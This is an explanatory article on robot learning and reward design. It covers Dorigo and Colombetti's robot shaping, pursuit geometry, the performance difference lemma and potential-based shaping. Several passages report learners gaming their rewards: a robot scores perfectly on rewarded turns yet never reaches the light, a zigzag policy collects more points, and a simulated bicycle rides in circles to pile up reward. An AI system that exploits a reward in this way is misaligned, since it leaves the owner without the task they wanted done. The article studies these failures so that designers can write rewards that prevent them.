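# Training robots so that success at each step means success at the task

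## What the robot is taught and what it is for

A small wheeled robot earns a reward every time it turns toward a moving light. After enough practice, it turns the right way almost every time. The light travels faster than the robot can drive, so the robot never reaches it.

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine acquires its behavior from practice or examples instead of having each response written by an engineer. Training often focuses on single moves because they are easy to judge. The robot's owner wants it to complete a longer task, such as reaching a light, charging its battery or putting parts in a bin. The robot above almost always makes the turns its trainer rewarded, but it has never done what its owner wanted. More of the same practice would not help, because its turns are already almost all correct. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti worked on the general problem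 in the 1990s, when they trained small robots by reward and punishment, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it senses and remembers. "If the left light sensor reads brighter than the right one, turn left" is part of a policy. A neural network that converts camera images into motor commands is also a policy. Some policies use only the current sensor readings, which limits what they can do. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) called the series of actions that such a robot can learn "pseudosequences". In a proper sequence, each action also depends on some internal state. For example, a robot that fetches something along a corridor and returns the same way needs to remember which leg of the trip it is on.

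A *reward* is a number that the learner receives after it acts, and training changes the policy so that the learner gets high numbers more often. The light follower might get plus one for turning so that the light is closer to the middle of its view, and minus one, a punishment, for turning away. The *reinforcement program* is the software that monitors the robot and issues these numbers. Later work calls it a reward function.

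*Local performance* is how well the robot does on single moves, as measured by the training signal. If the reinforcement program rewards 940 turns out of 1,000, local performance is 94 percent. *Global performance* is how well the robot accomplishes the whole task in its *conditions of use*, meaning the speeds, objects, lighting, noise and starting positions it will meet in its job. To measure it for the light follower, an engineer would run 50 *rollouts*, in which the robot acts on its own decisions from start to finish, and calculate the percentage in which it reached the light. No general formula converts one percentage into the other.

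The *target behavior* is the behavior the designers want to see. In *Incremental Robot Shaping*, Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, including Dorigo and Colombetti (1998), define behavior as the interaction between the robot's body and its environment. They point out that avoiding obstacles in an office is a different behavior from avoiding randomly placed clusters of small obstacles. By the same definition, the same turning policy produces two behaviors, depending on the light. The robot reaches a slow light but trails behind a fast one, so an engineer who looks only at the policy cannot tell which behavior the owner will get.

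Everything the trainer decides, from what to reward or demonstrate to the order and the conditions, makes up the *training strategy*.

### The AutonoMouse and ALECSYS

Dorigo and Colombetti called their approach *shaping*, a term from animal psychology. A trainer who wants a rat to press a lever first gives it food for facing the lever, then for approaching it, and finally only for pressing it. In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997) built a computational model of this procedure and used it to teach a mobile robot several tasks from the same set of innate behaviors.

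The Milan group, at the Politecnico di Milano, mostly used fairly small robots that it built itself. One model was the AutonoMouse II. The book *Robot Shaping* (Dorigo and Colombetti, 1998) sums up the project. *Crawling Towards the Light* (1999), Cosma Shalizi's review of the book, describes robots with motorized wheels, bumpers, directional sonar, and photo-sensors that averaged the light over broad fields, generally 180 degrees wide. The controlling software ran on desktop computers connected to the robot in real time by cable or modem. The tasks, which Shalizi says had a somewhat classic feel, included following a light, running home at a loud noise, gathering "food" and bringing it back, and searching for a light behind an obstacle.

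The learning system was ALECSYS, a parallel version of the classifier system invented by the computer scientist John Holland. A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action, such as "if the light is on the left, turn left". At each time step, every rule checks its condition against a list of messages, some from the sensors and some from other rules, and the rules that match propose their actions. When the proposed actions conflict, the stronger rule usually wins, and it uses up some of its strength in doing so. A reward then adds strength to the rules that caused the latest action, and a punishment removes it. Part of the change passes back to the rules that triggered those rules, and so on back along the chain, in a procedure called the "bucket brigade". A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones. In most applications, ALECSYS ran several such rule systems at once,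 each on a separate piece of the task.

The training worked, at least on tasks of this size. In *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, Dorigo (1995) reported that the real robot learned to approach a light source under several conditions of noise and "lesion" (deliberate damage). Shalizi found the results impressive, and noted that performance was higher on basic behaviors than on complex ones and higher in simulation than on real machines. In an earlier article, also called *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) reported that their simulation results carried over smoothly to real robots. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can transfer to real robots even if it performs less well on them. Dorigo and Colombetti also found that learning went best when both the robot's control architecture and its training method matched the structure of the behavior it had to learn.

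### The reinforcement program as a specification

A programmer who writes a controller by hand has to specify how the robot responds to each sensor reading, whereas a trainer writes a program that only recognizes good and bad behavior. Urzelai and colleagues describe this reinforcement program as a high-level specification of the desired behavior, which learning then translates into a working controller. Chris Adams, of a mobile robotics group at Edinburgh, describes the same idea in programming terms on the page *robot shaping*, where the designer states the task declaratively and the learning algorithm compiles that statement into a procedure.

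One advantage of this division of labor is that the reinforcement program does not depend on what is inside the controller. As Shalizi notes, the same program could in principle train classifier rules, a neural network or something else. Another advantage is that learning can account for facts that nobody wrote down. If one motor is weaker than the other, a robot that learns on its own body will end up with commands that suit the weak motor, even if the designer never noticed the defect. The 1998 book gives this as a main reason for using learning, since the designer does not have to describe every detail of the environment or tune the sensors finely.

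Even a compiler that works perfectly will reproduce the mistakes in a program. The light follower is an example. Its specification covers only turning, and the finished controller turns very well. The trainer expected good turning to bring the robot to the light, so the specification didn't include reaching it.

### Behavior Analysis and Training

Dorigo and Colombetti thought robot building needed its own discipline, comparable to software engineering, and named it behavior engineering. They proposed a method called Behavior Analysis and Training (BAT). Colombetti, Dorigo and Borghi (1996) presented it in detail and applied it to two mobile robots and a manipulator. BAT's stages are easiest to follow with an example from Shalizi's review, a robot that has to chase lights but run for shelter when it hears a loud noise.

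The designers begin by describing the application and the behavior requirements, covering the robot, the environment and the target behavior in enough detail to plan from. For a robot that chases a light, the description should include the speed of the light and the robot's top speed, so that the designers can see before training whether the light is too fast for the robot.

Behavior analysis breaks the target behavior into simpler ones, which here are following the light, running to shelter, and choosing between the two. Urzelai and colleagues say that only experience can tell a designer how far to break a behavior down. Grasping an object, for example, may be a single basic action in one project and a complex sequence in another.

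The designers turn the analysis into a machine through specification, design and implementation. They often find from the analysis that the robot lacks something it needs, such as a microphone for the noise robot. They also decide which parts to program by hand and which to leave to learning. Urzelai and colleagues advise against learning everything from scratch in many practical cases, because learning is slow and may never converge when the range of possible controllers is very large.

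The trainer writes the reinforcement program and decides whether to train the pieces of a behavior separately or all at once. The trainer is concerned with the information the robot needs to get from its first random moves to the target behavior, and can usually ignore the details of the learning algorithm.

The last stage is assessment, which has to establish both that the robot learned what the trainer taught and that the trainer taught the right thing. Urzelai and colleagues consider assessment more fundamental than ordinary software testing. A controller produced by long training, with many interacting parts, can be very hard to understand by inspection, and finding out what it does may take many experiments.

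Shalizi likes the method but describes it modestly, as the sound advice to divide and conquer plus some sensible suggestions on how to divide. He also observes that the book is light on theory, reporting that some training regimes work better than others without explaining why in quantitative terms. It therefore lacks the theory needed for a problem like the light follower's. A designer can go through every stage in order and still have no proof that good moves will add up to the task, unless somebody works it out for the case at hand.

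### Why they rewarded every move

An obvious remedy would be to reward the robot only when it reaches the light, which Shalizi himself says would be nice. The obstacle is the *credit assignment problem*, the difficulty of deciding which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a much later result.

Suppose the robot reaches a lamp after 300 moves and gets its one reward. Some moves brought it closer, some were detours, and one may have been a lucky bounce off a wall. The reward doesn't show which moves helped. Strengthening all 300 would reinforce the detours too, but if only the last few are strengthened, the robot learns nothing about how to begin. The bucket brigade passes some credit backward, but the credit has to travel along the whole chain of rules to reach those that were active long before the reward.

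The robot also has to receive the reward at least once to learn from it. If a task takes ten correct moves in a row and the robot chooses from four moves each time, random play finds the right sequence about once in a million attempts (4^10 = 1,048,576). That would take too long on a real robot. Luciw and colleagues had this problem with their earlier model, which learned sequences of behaviors through random exploration. As the number of available behaviors grew, learning took impractically long, so they turned to shaping in *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning*.

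Rewarding every move avoids both problems, because each reward concerns the action just taken and even a robot early in training gets some actions right. It is also easier for the trainer to grade a move than to supply the correct motor command.

In *Incremental Robot Shaping*, each learning module has its own reinforcement program, which grades every action immediately and uses only the sensor information available to that module. A reward makes the module more likely to give the same command for the same input, while a punishment shifts it toward the opposite command, on the assumption that the opposite of a wrong command is the right one. Learning switches on whenever performance drops below a set level, which Urzelai and colleagues put at 90 percent positive signals in their example. At that level, learning would stay off in a light-following module with 94 percent positive signals, even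 as the light disappeared into the distance.

In addition to those grades, Urzelai and colleagues tested how the modules worked together on the whole task. A genetic algorithm adjusted the connections between the modules and kept producing new controllers until one met the criteria for that task.

A trainer who gives immediate rewards has to predict which actions will lead to success. Rewarding a turn toward the light, for example, assumes that such turns lead to the light, and this prediction can be wrong. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) combined immediate rewards from a trainer with a delayed reward for reaching a target, and proposed two algorithms that could use the trainer's rewards even when these were "locally wrong and misleading". They based the algorithms on Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and tested them on a simple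 simulated robot in a grid world. The delayed reward gives the learner a way to correct for the trainer's mistakes, but it would do little for the robot behind the fast light, which never reaches its target and so never receives that reward.

The task can also fail when the trainer judges every step correctly. If the noise comes and goes every few seconds, the noise robot is right to head for the light in silence and right to turn back toward the shelter when the noise starts. But if both places are far enough away, it will shuttle between them and reach neither, even though the trainer rewards every choice. Shalizi says the hard part of the trainer's work is rewarding the modules that coordinate the others, where "purely local decisions about what to reward" have to produce correct global behavior.

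The trainer therefore has decisions to make well before the first reward. The trainer must first decide whether the robot can do the task at all, and whether moves that look good would add up to doing it. The trainer then has to write a reward that agrees with the task, divide the task into behaviors, and choose the order in which to train them. Where a person can show the robot what to do, the trainer must decide how far to rely on demonstrations. The training conditions have to resemble the conditions of use closely enough that the learned behavior still works there. Finally, the trainer has to decide how to assess the finished robot, and how much a high training score should count in its favor.

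## Checking that the task can be done and that good moves add up to it

Some arithmetic before training can show whether the light follower can reach its light and how often it has to turn the right way to get there. The following example uses invented round numbers. The robot always drives at its full speed of 10 cm/s and makes one move per second. The reinforcement program rewards a move if the robot heads within 45 degrees of the light. Local performance is the share of moves that meet this condition, and global performance is whether, and how soon, the robot touches the light.

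### A light that moves straight away

Suppose the light starts 100 cm in front of the robot and moves directly away from it at 15 cm/s. A robot that chases perfectly heads straight for the light and earns every reward, but the gap widens by 5 cm each second and reaches 200 cm after 20 seconds. No other way of driving would do better, because the robot is already moving at full speed directly toward the light.

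Against a slower light the robot can succeed, and can even afford some mistakes. Let p be the share of correct moves, and suppose that correct moves head exactly for the light while wrong moves head exactly away from it. The robot's average speed toward the light is then 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1) cm/s. The gap shrinks on average only if this exceeds the speed of the light, which gives the condition

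p > (robot speed + light speed) / (2 × robot speed).

| Light speed | Share of correct moves needed | Average time to reach the light with 95 percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm/s | more than 60 percent | 14 s |
| 5 cm/s | more than 75 percent | 25 s |
| 8 cm/s | more than 90 percent | 100 s |
| 9 cm/s | more than 95 percent | no progress on average |
| 10 cm/s or more | unattainable | the robot falls behind |

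When 90 percent of its moves are correct, the robot gains on the 5 cm/s light at 3 cm/s and closes the 100 cm gap in about 33 seconds. With the same accuracy, it doesn't gain on the 8 cm/s light on average.

These thresholds depend on what the right and wrong moves are. If the wrong moves go sideways, left and right equally often, they waste time but don't carry the robot backward. The required share of right moves then falls to 50 percent for a light moving at 5 cm/s and 80 percent for one moving at 8 cm/s.

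Correct moves can also make less progress than the formula assumes. A robot that zigzags, heading almost 45 degrees to the left of the light and then almost as far to the right, earns a reward on every move. But it advances at only about 7.1 cm/s (10 × cos 45°), so it slowly falls behind a light that moves at 8 cm/s. Under all these assumptions, though, the robot cannot reach a light that moves straight away from it at 10 cm/s or more.

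Whether the robot can reach the light depends on the light's direction as well as its speed, so designers need to know both before they can call the task possible. If the light travels in a straight line, the robot can meet it by steering a collision course, which keeps the direction to the light constant while the distance shrinks. To do this, the robot has to match the light's speed across the line that joins them. For a light moving at 15 cm/s, that speed is 15 cm/s times the sine of the angle between the light's course and the line. A robot moving at 10 cm/s can therefore meet the light if the light's course points within about 42 degrees of the robot. Otherwise the light gets past.

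### A light that moves in a circle

Now suppose the light moves at 15 cm/s around a circle of radius 100 cm, and the robot starts at the center. Heading straight for a moving target at every moment is called pure pursuit, and mathematicians have studied it since at least 1732. The circular version is usually known as the dog and duck problem. In the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1920, A. S. Hathaway asked for the dog's path and the distance it swims to capture the duck. The National Curve Bank reproduces Hathaway's statement of the problem.

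A robot that drives by pure pursuit scores 100 percent on the reward because it always heads straight for the light. In a step-by-step calculation with these speeds, it gets within about 45 cm of the light after roughly 9 seconds. It then falls back and ends up following the light around a smaller circle, 67 cm in radius, staying about 75 cm from the light.

Once the gap is steady, the robot and the light must complete their laps in the same time. The robot moves at two thirds of the light's speed, so it follows a smaller circle with two thirds of the radius, or 66.7 cm. The robot's heading is tangent to its own circle and also points at the light, so the center, the robot and the light form a right triangle with sides of 66.7 cm, 74.5 cm and 100 cm.

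The mathematical literature agrees. Yoshihara (2024), in *Elliptical Pursuit and Evasion*, derived the general result for a pursuer with n times the speed of its target, where n is less than 1 and the target circles at radius a. The pursuer settles on a circle of radius n × a, at a distance of a × √(1 − n²) from the target. With n = 2/3 and a = 100 cm, these are the same 66.7 cm and 74.5 cm. Bernhart (1959), in *Curves of General Pursuit*, gives formulas that lead to the same circle by another route. One of them, from the mathematician Ernesto Cesàro, gives the rate at which the gap changes, and in the robot's numbers this rate is

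15 × cos(φ) − 10 cm/s,

where φ is the angle between the two directions of travel. At the start the light moves at right angles to the robot's heading, so the robot closes in at its full 10 cm/s. As the robot curves in behind the light, φ shrinks and more of the light's speed carries it directly away. The gap stops changing when φ is about 48 degrees, because the cosine is then two thirds.

Yoshihara's proof that the trailing position is stable covers only a pursuer that is already near it, and he noted that a proof for every starting position would be harder. In his numerical example, a pursuer that started at the center of the circle and moved at half the target's speed settled where the formula predicts. The gap should approach its final value in shrinking swings whenever n is below about 0.89, as it is here. When he replaced the circle with an ellipse, the pursuer's path was not a smaller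 ellipse, but the chase still settled into a repeating pattern.

Only the ratio of the pursuer's speed to the target's affects the shape of the chase. Yoshihara proved that the target can speed up and slow down without changing the pursuer's path, as long as the pursuer's speed changes in proportion, and *On Pursuit Curves* makes the same observation. A robot at 20 cm/s behind a light at 30 cm/s would trace the same curve as a robot at 10 cm/s behind a light at 15 cm/s, in half the time. If the light speeds up when the robot is already at its top speed, the ratio changes, so designers have to check the whole range of ratios that the robot will meet.

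### Heading for where the light will be

The robot can catch the circling light if, instead of heading for the light, it drives straight to the point on the circle that is 1.5 radians (86 degrees) ahead of the light's starting position. The light travels 150 cm of arc to reach this point, and the robot travels 100 cm. Both take 10 seconds, so they meet.

The robot's local score for this successful run is zero because its heading never comes within 45 degrees of the light, as it must to earn a reward. The heading is 86 degrees away from the light at the start and 56 degrees away just before contact. A high local score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the task, and training on this reward would steer the robot away from the successful route and toward the endless chase.

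Good intermediate scores can also lead to success at the task. Bernhart recounts a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood discussed in 1953, about a lion and a man who run at the same top speed in a closed arena. If the man runs in a circle and the lion runs straight at him, the lion needs infinite time to catch him. If the lion instead stays on the line from the center of the circle to the man, it catches him.

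This example applies to the robot if the light slows to 10 cm/s. A robot that starts at the center and stays on the line from there to the light reaches it after a quarter of a lap, in about 16 seconds. Its heading turns steadily from 0 to 90 degrees away from the light, so it earns rewards in the first half of the run and none in the second, for a score of 50 percent. A robot that uses pure pursuit, always heading straight for the light, scores 100 percent but never reaches it.

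Driving to a point ahead of the light takes more information than pure pursuit. The robot has to know the light's speed and direction and the size of its circle. Light sensors that average over half the field of view, like those on the Milan robots, would not give all of this in one reading, so the robot would need memory or better sensors. A robot that only knows where the circle is could drive to any point on it and wait. The drive takes 10 seconds and the light completes a lap in about 42, so they would meet within about 52 seconds of the start.

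Both methods rely on the light keeping to its path. If someone steers the light to avoid the robot, feasibility has to be checked again. *Pure Pursuit with an Effector* cites Chernous'ko's result that a fast evader on a straight path can avoid capture by any number of slower pursuers while deviating from that path by an arbitrarily small amount. The result concerns point capture, in which a pursuer has to reach the evader's exact position. A robot that only has to come within half a meter has an easier task.

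Bernhart reports that, when the man and the lion have equal speeds, Abram Besicovitch found a spiral of straight segments on which the man escapes a lion that always stays on the radius. Littlewood argued that the man can escape whatever the lion does, but Bernhart was not convinced that this argument covered every case.

### What each move costs

Geometry is enough for the case of a single light, but a designer with another robot and task needs a more general test. Shalizi wished the 1998 book had included such theory. Kakade and Langford supplied part of it four years later in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). They proved what is now called the performance difference lemma, which exactly relates the quality of single actions to the quality of a whole run.

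The lemma uses two quantities, V*(s) and Q*(s, a). For a task that either succeeds or fails, V*(s), the value of the state, is the chance of success if the best possible driver takes over from the robot in state s. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, including the time left. Q*(s, a) is the chance of success if the robot makes its own next move, a, from that same state before the driver takes over.

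The difference V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the loss from that one move. It can't be negative, because no move improves on the best driver's prospects, and it is zero when no other move is better.

For a run of H moves, the lemma then takes this form:

value of the best policy − value of the learned policy = the sum, over the H moves, of the average loss V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

The averages are over the states the learned policy reaches in its own rollouts and the actions it takes there. They exclude states that appear only in the best driver's runs or a demonstrator's.

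The proof adds up the changes in the best driver's chance of success. Before the first move, this chance is V* at the starting state. Each move by the robot lowers it, on average, by the loss from that move. After the last move, the driver has nothing left to do, so the chance is one if the robot succeeded and zero if it failed. The average drop from start to finish must therefore equal the sum of the average drops along the way.

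For tasks with other rewards, V* and Q* are expected totals of future reward, and the same sum holds. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the version for a fixed number of moves as an exercise. Kakade and Langford stated their version for runs that never end, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. They scale their values so that the factor 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of moves. When γ = 0.99, this factor is 100.

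The lemma gives the earlier result for the light that moves straight away at 5 cm/s. Let the global measure be the time until contact, which the designers want to keep short. The best policy closes 5 cm per second and needs 20 seconds from the start. A correct move adds no time, since the best policy would have made it too. A wrong move uses up one second and widens the gap by 15 cm, which the best policy needs another 3 seconds to close, so each wrong move adds 4 seconds in total.

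If one move in ten is wrong, an average run of T seconds contains T/10 wrong moves, so T = 20 + 4 × T/10, which gives 33.3 seconds, as before. If one move in four is wrong, which is the 75 percent threshold, each second of driving adds a second of delay on average, so the run never ends. Behind a light at 8 cm/s, each wrong move adds 10 seconds, so the robot can make far fewer of them and still finish.

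Unlike the chase along a straight line, pure pursuit of the circling light can stop bringing the robot closer to contact. Once the robot has settled on the inner circle, it could still intercept the light in about 17 seconds by driving across to the far side. If it keeps pursuing for another second, its position relative to the light is the same, and interception would still take about 17 seconds. Each second of pursuit therefore delays interception by a full second, yet the reinforcement program rewards every one of these moves.

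### When a local score is a guarantee

A trainer can turn the lemma into a requirement on the training signal. Suppose a robot makes 300 moves per run to put a part in a bin. The best policy would succeed 98 percent of the time, and the owner needs 90 percent. The losses from all 300 moves can then total at most 8 percentage points.

If a correct move never lowers the chance of success and no wrong move lowers it by more than 2 points, the robot can average four wrong moves per run, so it needs a local score of about 98.7 percent. If one wrong move can ruin the run, for example by crushing the part, the robot can make only about one wrong move in 3,700, and the required score rises to 99.97 percent. Both figures are safe limits, and the robot may do better in practice because many wrong moves will do less harm than the worst one.

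The calculation also assumes that moves scored as correct are harmless, which is the assumption that fails in the case of the circling light. If each of these moves lowered the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, 300 of them would lower it by 15 points, and a robot with a perfect local score would succeed only 83 percent of the time.

The robot also has to move correctly in the states that matter most. In the straight chase, a wrong move loses 4 seconds wherever it happens, so the trainer only needs to know the share of correct moves. In most tasks, a mistake does more harm in some states than in others. A robot can make 99 percent of its moves correctly on the way to the bin and still drop the part almost every time it opens its gripper, because opening the gripper is only one move in 300. Weighting each move by the harm a mistake would do would reveal this failure, which a simple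 percentage hides.

Learning changes which states the robot visits. Kakade and Langford demonstrated this with a constructed two-state problem. The policy at first spent 20 percent of its time in the second state. As it learned to collect reward in the first state, that share fell as low as one in ten million, and overall improvement stalled. A local average from such a period provides almost no information about the second state, however many moves it includes.

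A related problem arises when trainers test whether any single change would improve the current policy. Kakade and Langford called it a "measure mismatch". A robot that trails the circling light gains nothing by changing one move if it then returns to pure pursuit, because it soon settles on the inner circle again. Every small test around its usual states shows no improvement, so the trainer may conclude that the policy is as good as it can be. A different move would lead to contact only from states on the interception route, which the robot never drives.

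Kakade and Langford put a limit on how misleading such tests can be. Suppose no policy could gain more than ε per move, on average over the states the robot visits, by replacing the robot's moves one at a time. The robot's policy then falls short of the best one by at most ε/(1 − γ), multiplied by the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the robot does. If the robot never visits a state the best policy needs, this ratio is infinite and the limit is useless. They proposed starting practice runs from a wide spread of states, preferably including those a good policy tends to visit.

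Nobody knows V* exactly, because measuring it would require the best policy. But the lemma holds for any two policies, so the designers can use a competent one as the reference, such as a person operating the robot by remote control. They can take states from the robot's own rollouts and have the person finish the run, taking over sometimes before the robot's next move and sometimes after it. The difference in success rates estimates the loss from that move. Some losses may be negative, meaning the robot's move was better than the person's would have been.

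Small losses take many runs to detect. In Kakade and Langford's analysis, halving the error in an estimate of these losses takes about four times as many runs. When a robot makes 300 moves per run, losses far too small to notice individually can still together determine whether the task succeeds, so it is still necessary to test whole runs directly.

### Best attainable and good enough

The lemma measures how far a policy is from the best one, which may itself be useless. When the light moves directly away from the robot at 15 cm/s, every policy has zero chance of touching it. V* and Q* are then zero everywhere, no move loses value, and every policy counts as optimal, including one that makes the robot spin on the spot.

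Measuring the final distance would at least separate the policies. After 20 seconds the perfect chaser is 200 cm behind the light, while a robot that drives the other way is 600 cm behind. The chaser clearly scores best, but it still can't reach the light.

A designer therefore needs to know the value of the best policy and the total loss of the learned one. The robot meets the owner's requirement only if the value minus the loss is high enough. When a robot fails its final test, Urzelai and colleagues look for the cause in either the learning or the teaching. But a robot chasing a light it cannot catch may fail even after learning perfectly from the best available teaching. More training would not help that robot, so the designers should give it a faster motor or a different job.

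"Best" also has to mean best for the robot being trained. A driver who sees the whole room from above can intercept the circling light in 10 seconds, but a robot with two crude light sensors and no memory may be unable to do the same. If the designers judge the task by the overhead driver, they will call it feasible and then blame the training for failures caused by the robot's limited sensors. A person who drives the robot by remote control should therefore see only what its sensors provide.

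### Working out the required score

The check begins with a precise global measure. "Reach the light" could mean touching it, coming within 50 cm of it once, or staying that close for a minute. With the circling light, a robot that uses pure pursuit would come within 50 cm on its first approach, but it would not touch the light or stay that close for a minute. Suppose the owner requires the robot to touch the light within 60 seconds in at least 95 percent of runs.

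The designers next need the range of each condition the robot will face in use. Suppose the light always moves straight away from the robot, starts no more than 100 cm ahead, and travels at 2 to 8 cm/s. The designers should get these limits from the place where the robot will work, because a light that moves more slowly in training than in use would make the calculation too optimistic.

The feasibility check then uses the hardest case, a light moving at 8 cm/s with a lead of 100 cm. A perfect robot gains 2 cm each second and reaches the light after 50 seconds, 10 seconds before the deadline, so the task is possible. If the light moved faster than about 8.3 cm/s with the same lead, even a perfect robot would miss the deadline. If the light sometimes travels at 9 cm/s, the designers have to change the robot or the requirement before training.

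The last step is to find the local score that the robot needs. For runs behind the 8 cm/s light to average 60 seconds, the robot can lose an average of only 10 seconds per run, which is the delay caused by one wrong move. One wrong move in 60 corresponds to a score of 98.3 percent. A robot with this score averages 60 seconds, but if its errors are random and independent, it meets the deadline in only about 74 percent of runs, which is short of 95 percent.

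To succeed in 95 percent of runs, the robot needs to make about 99.4 percent of its moves correctly. Clustered errors would change this figure, so the designers should count them in real rollouts. The correct moves also have to head almost exactly for the light, which a reward for any heading within 45 degrees doesn't ensure. With the 90 percent threshold from Urzelai and colleagues, the robot could stop learning at a score that gets it no closer, on average, to a light moving at 8 cm/s.

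The same procedure gives a different result for the circling light. The task is feasible, but no score on this reward guarantees success. The robot fails with a score of 100 percent and succeeds with a score of zero, so the trainer has to reward something else.

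## Writing a reward that agrees with the task

The trainer could reward the circling-light robot for heading toward the light, for getting closer to it, for heading to the point where their paths will meet, or only for touching it. As before, the robot starts at the center of a circle with a radius of 100 cm and drives at 10 cm/s, and the light travels around that circle at 15 cm/s. Suppose the owner wants contact within 60 seconds.

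### Four rewards for the light

A reward for heading toward the light needs very little equipment, because two photo-sensors can show which side is brighter. The robot also learns from it quickly, because even a random heading falls within 45 degrees of the light a quarter of the time, and the robot earns its first rewards almost at once.

Meeden (1996), in *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, gave a similar reward to a real robot, a modified toy car in a box with a light in one corner. When its goal was to seek the light, the car received a punishment for every move that didn't follow the brightness gradient. The car's turning radius was larger than the short side of the box, so it may sometimes have needed to back away from the light, and be punished for doing so, before it could drive toward it.

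A robot using pure pursuit earns every one of these rewards but never reaches the circling light. The rewards also cause a problem when the robot can catch the light, because contact ends the run and no more points come in. If the light moves straight away at 5 cm/s, a robot that drives directly at it makes contact in 20 seconds and collects 20 points. A robot that zigzags at almost 45 degrees closes the gap at only about 2 cm/s, so it takes about 48 seconds and collects about 48 points. Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximize the total reward over a run, so they would favor the zigzag.

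To reward the robot for getting closer to the light, the reinforcement program has to measure the distance between them. Brightness is a rough substitute, since the light looks brighter from nearby. An overhead camera in the training room would be more accurate, and the robot wouldn't have to carry it, because only the reinforcement program needs the measurement.

The simplest version of the program gives plus one if the last move brought the robot closer to the lamp and minus one if it didn't. With a stationary lamp, about half of all headings bring the robot closer. If the lamp moves directly away from the robot at 5 cm/s, only a third of headings do, and at 8 cm/s only a fifth. At 10 cm/s or more, no heading does, so every move is punished and the robot learns nothing about steering. In a module like those of Urzelai and colleagues, where a punishment shifts the robot toward the opposite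 command, punishment after a correct turn would push it toward the wrong turn, and punishment after the wrong turn would push it back.

The program could instead reward the robot by the number of centimeters it gains or loses on the light. If the light recedes at 15 cm/s, the best move scores −5 and the worst −25, so the robot can at least learn to chase the light, even though it can't catch it.

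In the first second, a robot that heads straight for the circling light closes the gap by almost 10 cm, while a robot on the interception route closes it by less than 2 cm. A trainer who judges single moves would therefore teach pursuit. Over the whole run, however, interception closes the gap by 100 cm, while pursuit closes it by only about 25 cm, because the pursuing robot's gap shrinks to 45 cm and then widens to 75 cm.

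A reward for heading to the meeting point gives feedback on every move and leads to contact. To calculate it, the program needs the light's position, speed and direction, the size of its circle, and the robot's speed. The trainer has to solve the task first, and any mistake in the solution goes into the reward. If the light slows to 12 cm/s while the program still uses 15, a robot with a perfect score arrives 2.5 seconds early, when the light is still 30 cm away. A robot that finds another good method, such as waiting on the circle, earns nothing for it. If the light is faster than the robot and moves directly away from it, there is no meeting point.

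A reward given only when the robot touches the light requires a bumper to detect contact and a brightness reading so that hitting a wall doesn't count. It leaves the method to the robot, which follows textbook advice that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) condensed to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". However, learning is slow because the robot learns nothing until it happens to touch the light.

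Many trainers therefore keep the reward for the outcome and add smaller rewards as guidance, as Caironi and Dorigo did. They expected Q-learning to converge much faster if a trainer helped by judging how well each action led toward the goal. Their algorithms had to work even when some of the guidance was wrong. A trainer can also choose guidance that cannot change which policy is best.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

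In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a model bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters near the starting point.

Circling can earn the learner more points than riding to the goal. Suppose it gets one point for each meter the bicycle moves toward the goal and loses nothing when the bicycle moves away. On a circle with a radius of 30 meters, the bicycle gets about 60 meters closer to a distant goal in one half of each lap and retreats by the same distance in the other half, so the learner earns about 60 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 meters away earns 1,000 points, and then the ride ends. After 17 laps, the learner has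 earned more than that by circling, and it can keep going.

The robot could do the same with a stationary lamp. If it starts 100 cm away and alternates between driving 10 cm forward and 10 cm back, it earns 10 points every two seconds, or 300 points in a minute. Driving to the lamp would earn only 100.

A reward for balancing can have a similar effect. Course slides from Brown University (2024) point out that the balancing rewards may add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. If turning toward the goal risks a fall, the best policy under such a reward may be to keep circling.

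The bicycle problem also became easier as algorithms improved. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) describes work published about 20 years later in which a single learner learned, without any shaping, to steer the bicycle to the target without falling. Trainers should therefore try the plain task reward first if their algorithm might learn from it.

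### Potential-based shaping

The remedy for the circling bicycle is to subtract as much for a retreat as the learner earned for the approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The trainer assigns each state a number Φ, called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. On each move, the learner receives the ordinary task reward plus a shaping reward

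F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. When γ = 1, F is the change in potential.

The potential could be minus the robot's distance from the light in centimeters. If the robot is 100 cm from the light, then 90, then 95, then 80, the three shaping rewards are +10, −5 and +15, for a total of 20. The total depends only on the first and last distances, because each distance in between is added once and subtracted once. A robot that leaves a state and returns to it therefore earns a total shaping reward of zero.

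The same cancellation works with discounting. The first move contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second counts γ times as much, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the Φ(s₁) term. After T moves, the total is

γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the run continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the trainer has to set the potential of the finished state to zero. In both cases the total shaping reward is −Φ(first state), which the robot can't change because it depends only on where the run began.

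Setting the final potential to zero matters for runs that hit the time limit. After 60 seconds, a robot pursuing the circling light is about 75 cm away from it, so its potential jumps from −75 to 0 and it receives 75 points. With the 25 points it gained on the way, its shaping reward totals 100, the same as for a robot that touched the light. The shaping reward is therefore the same for every run, and only the reward for contact separates success from failure.

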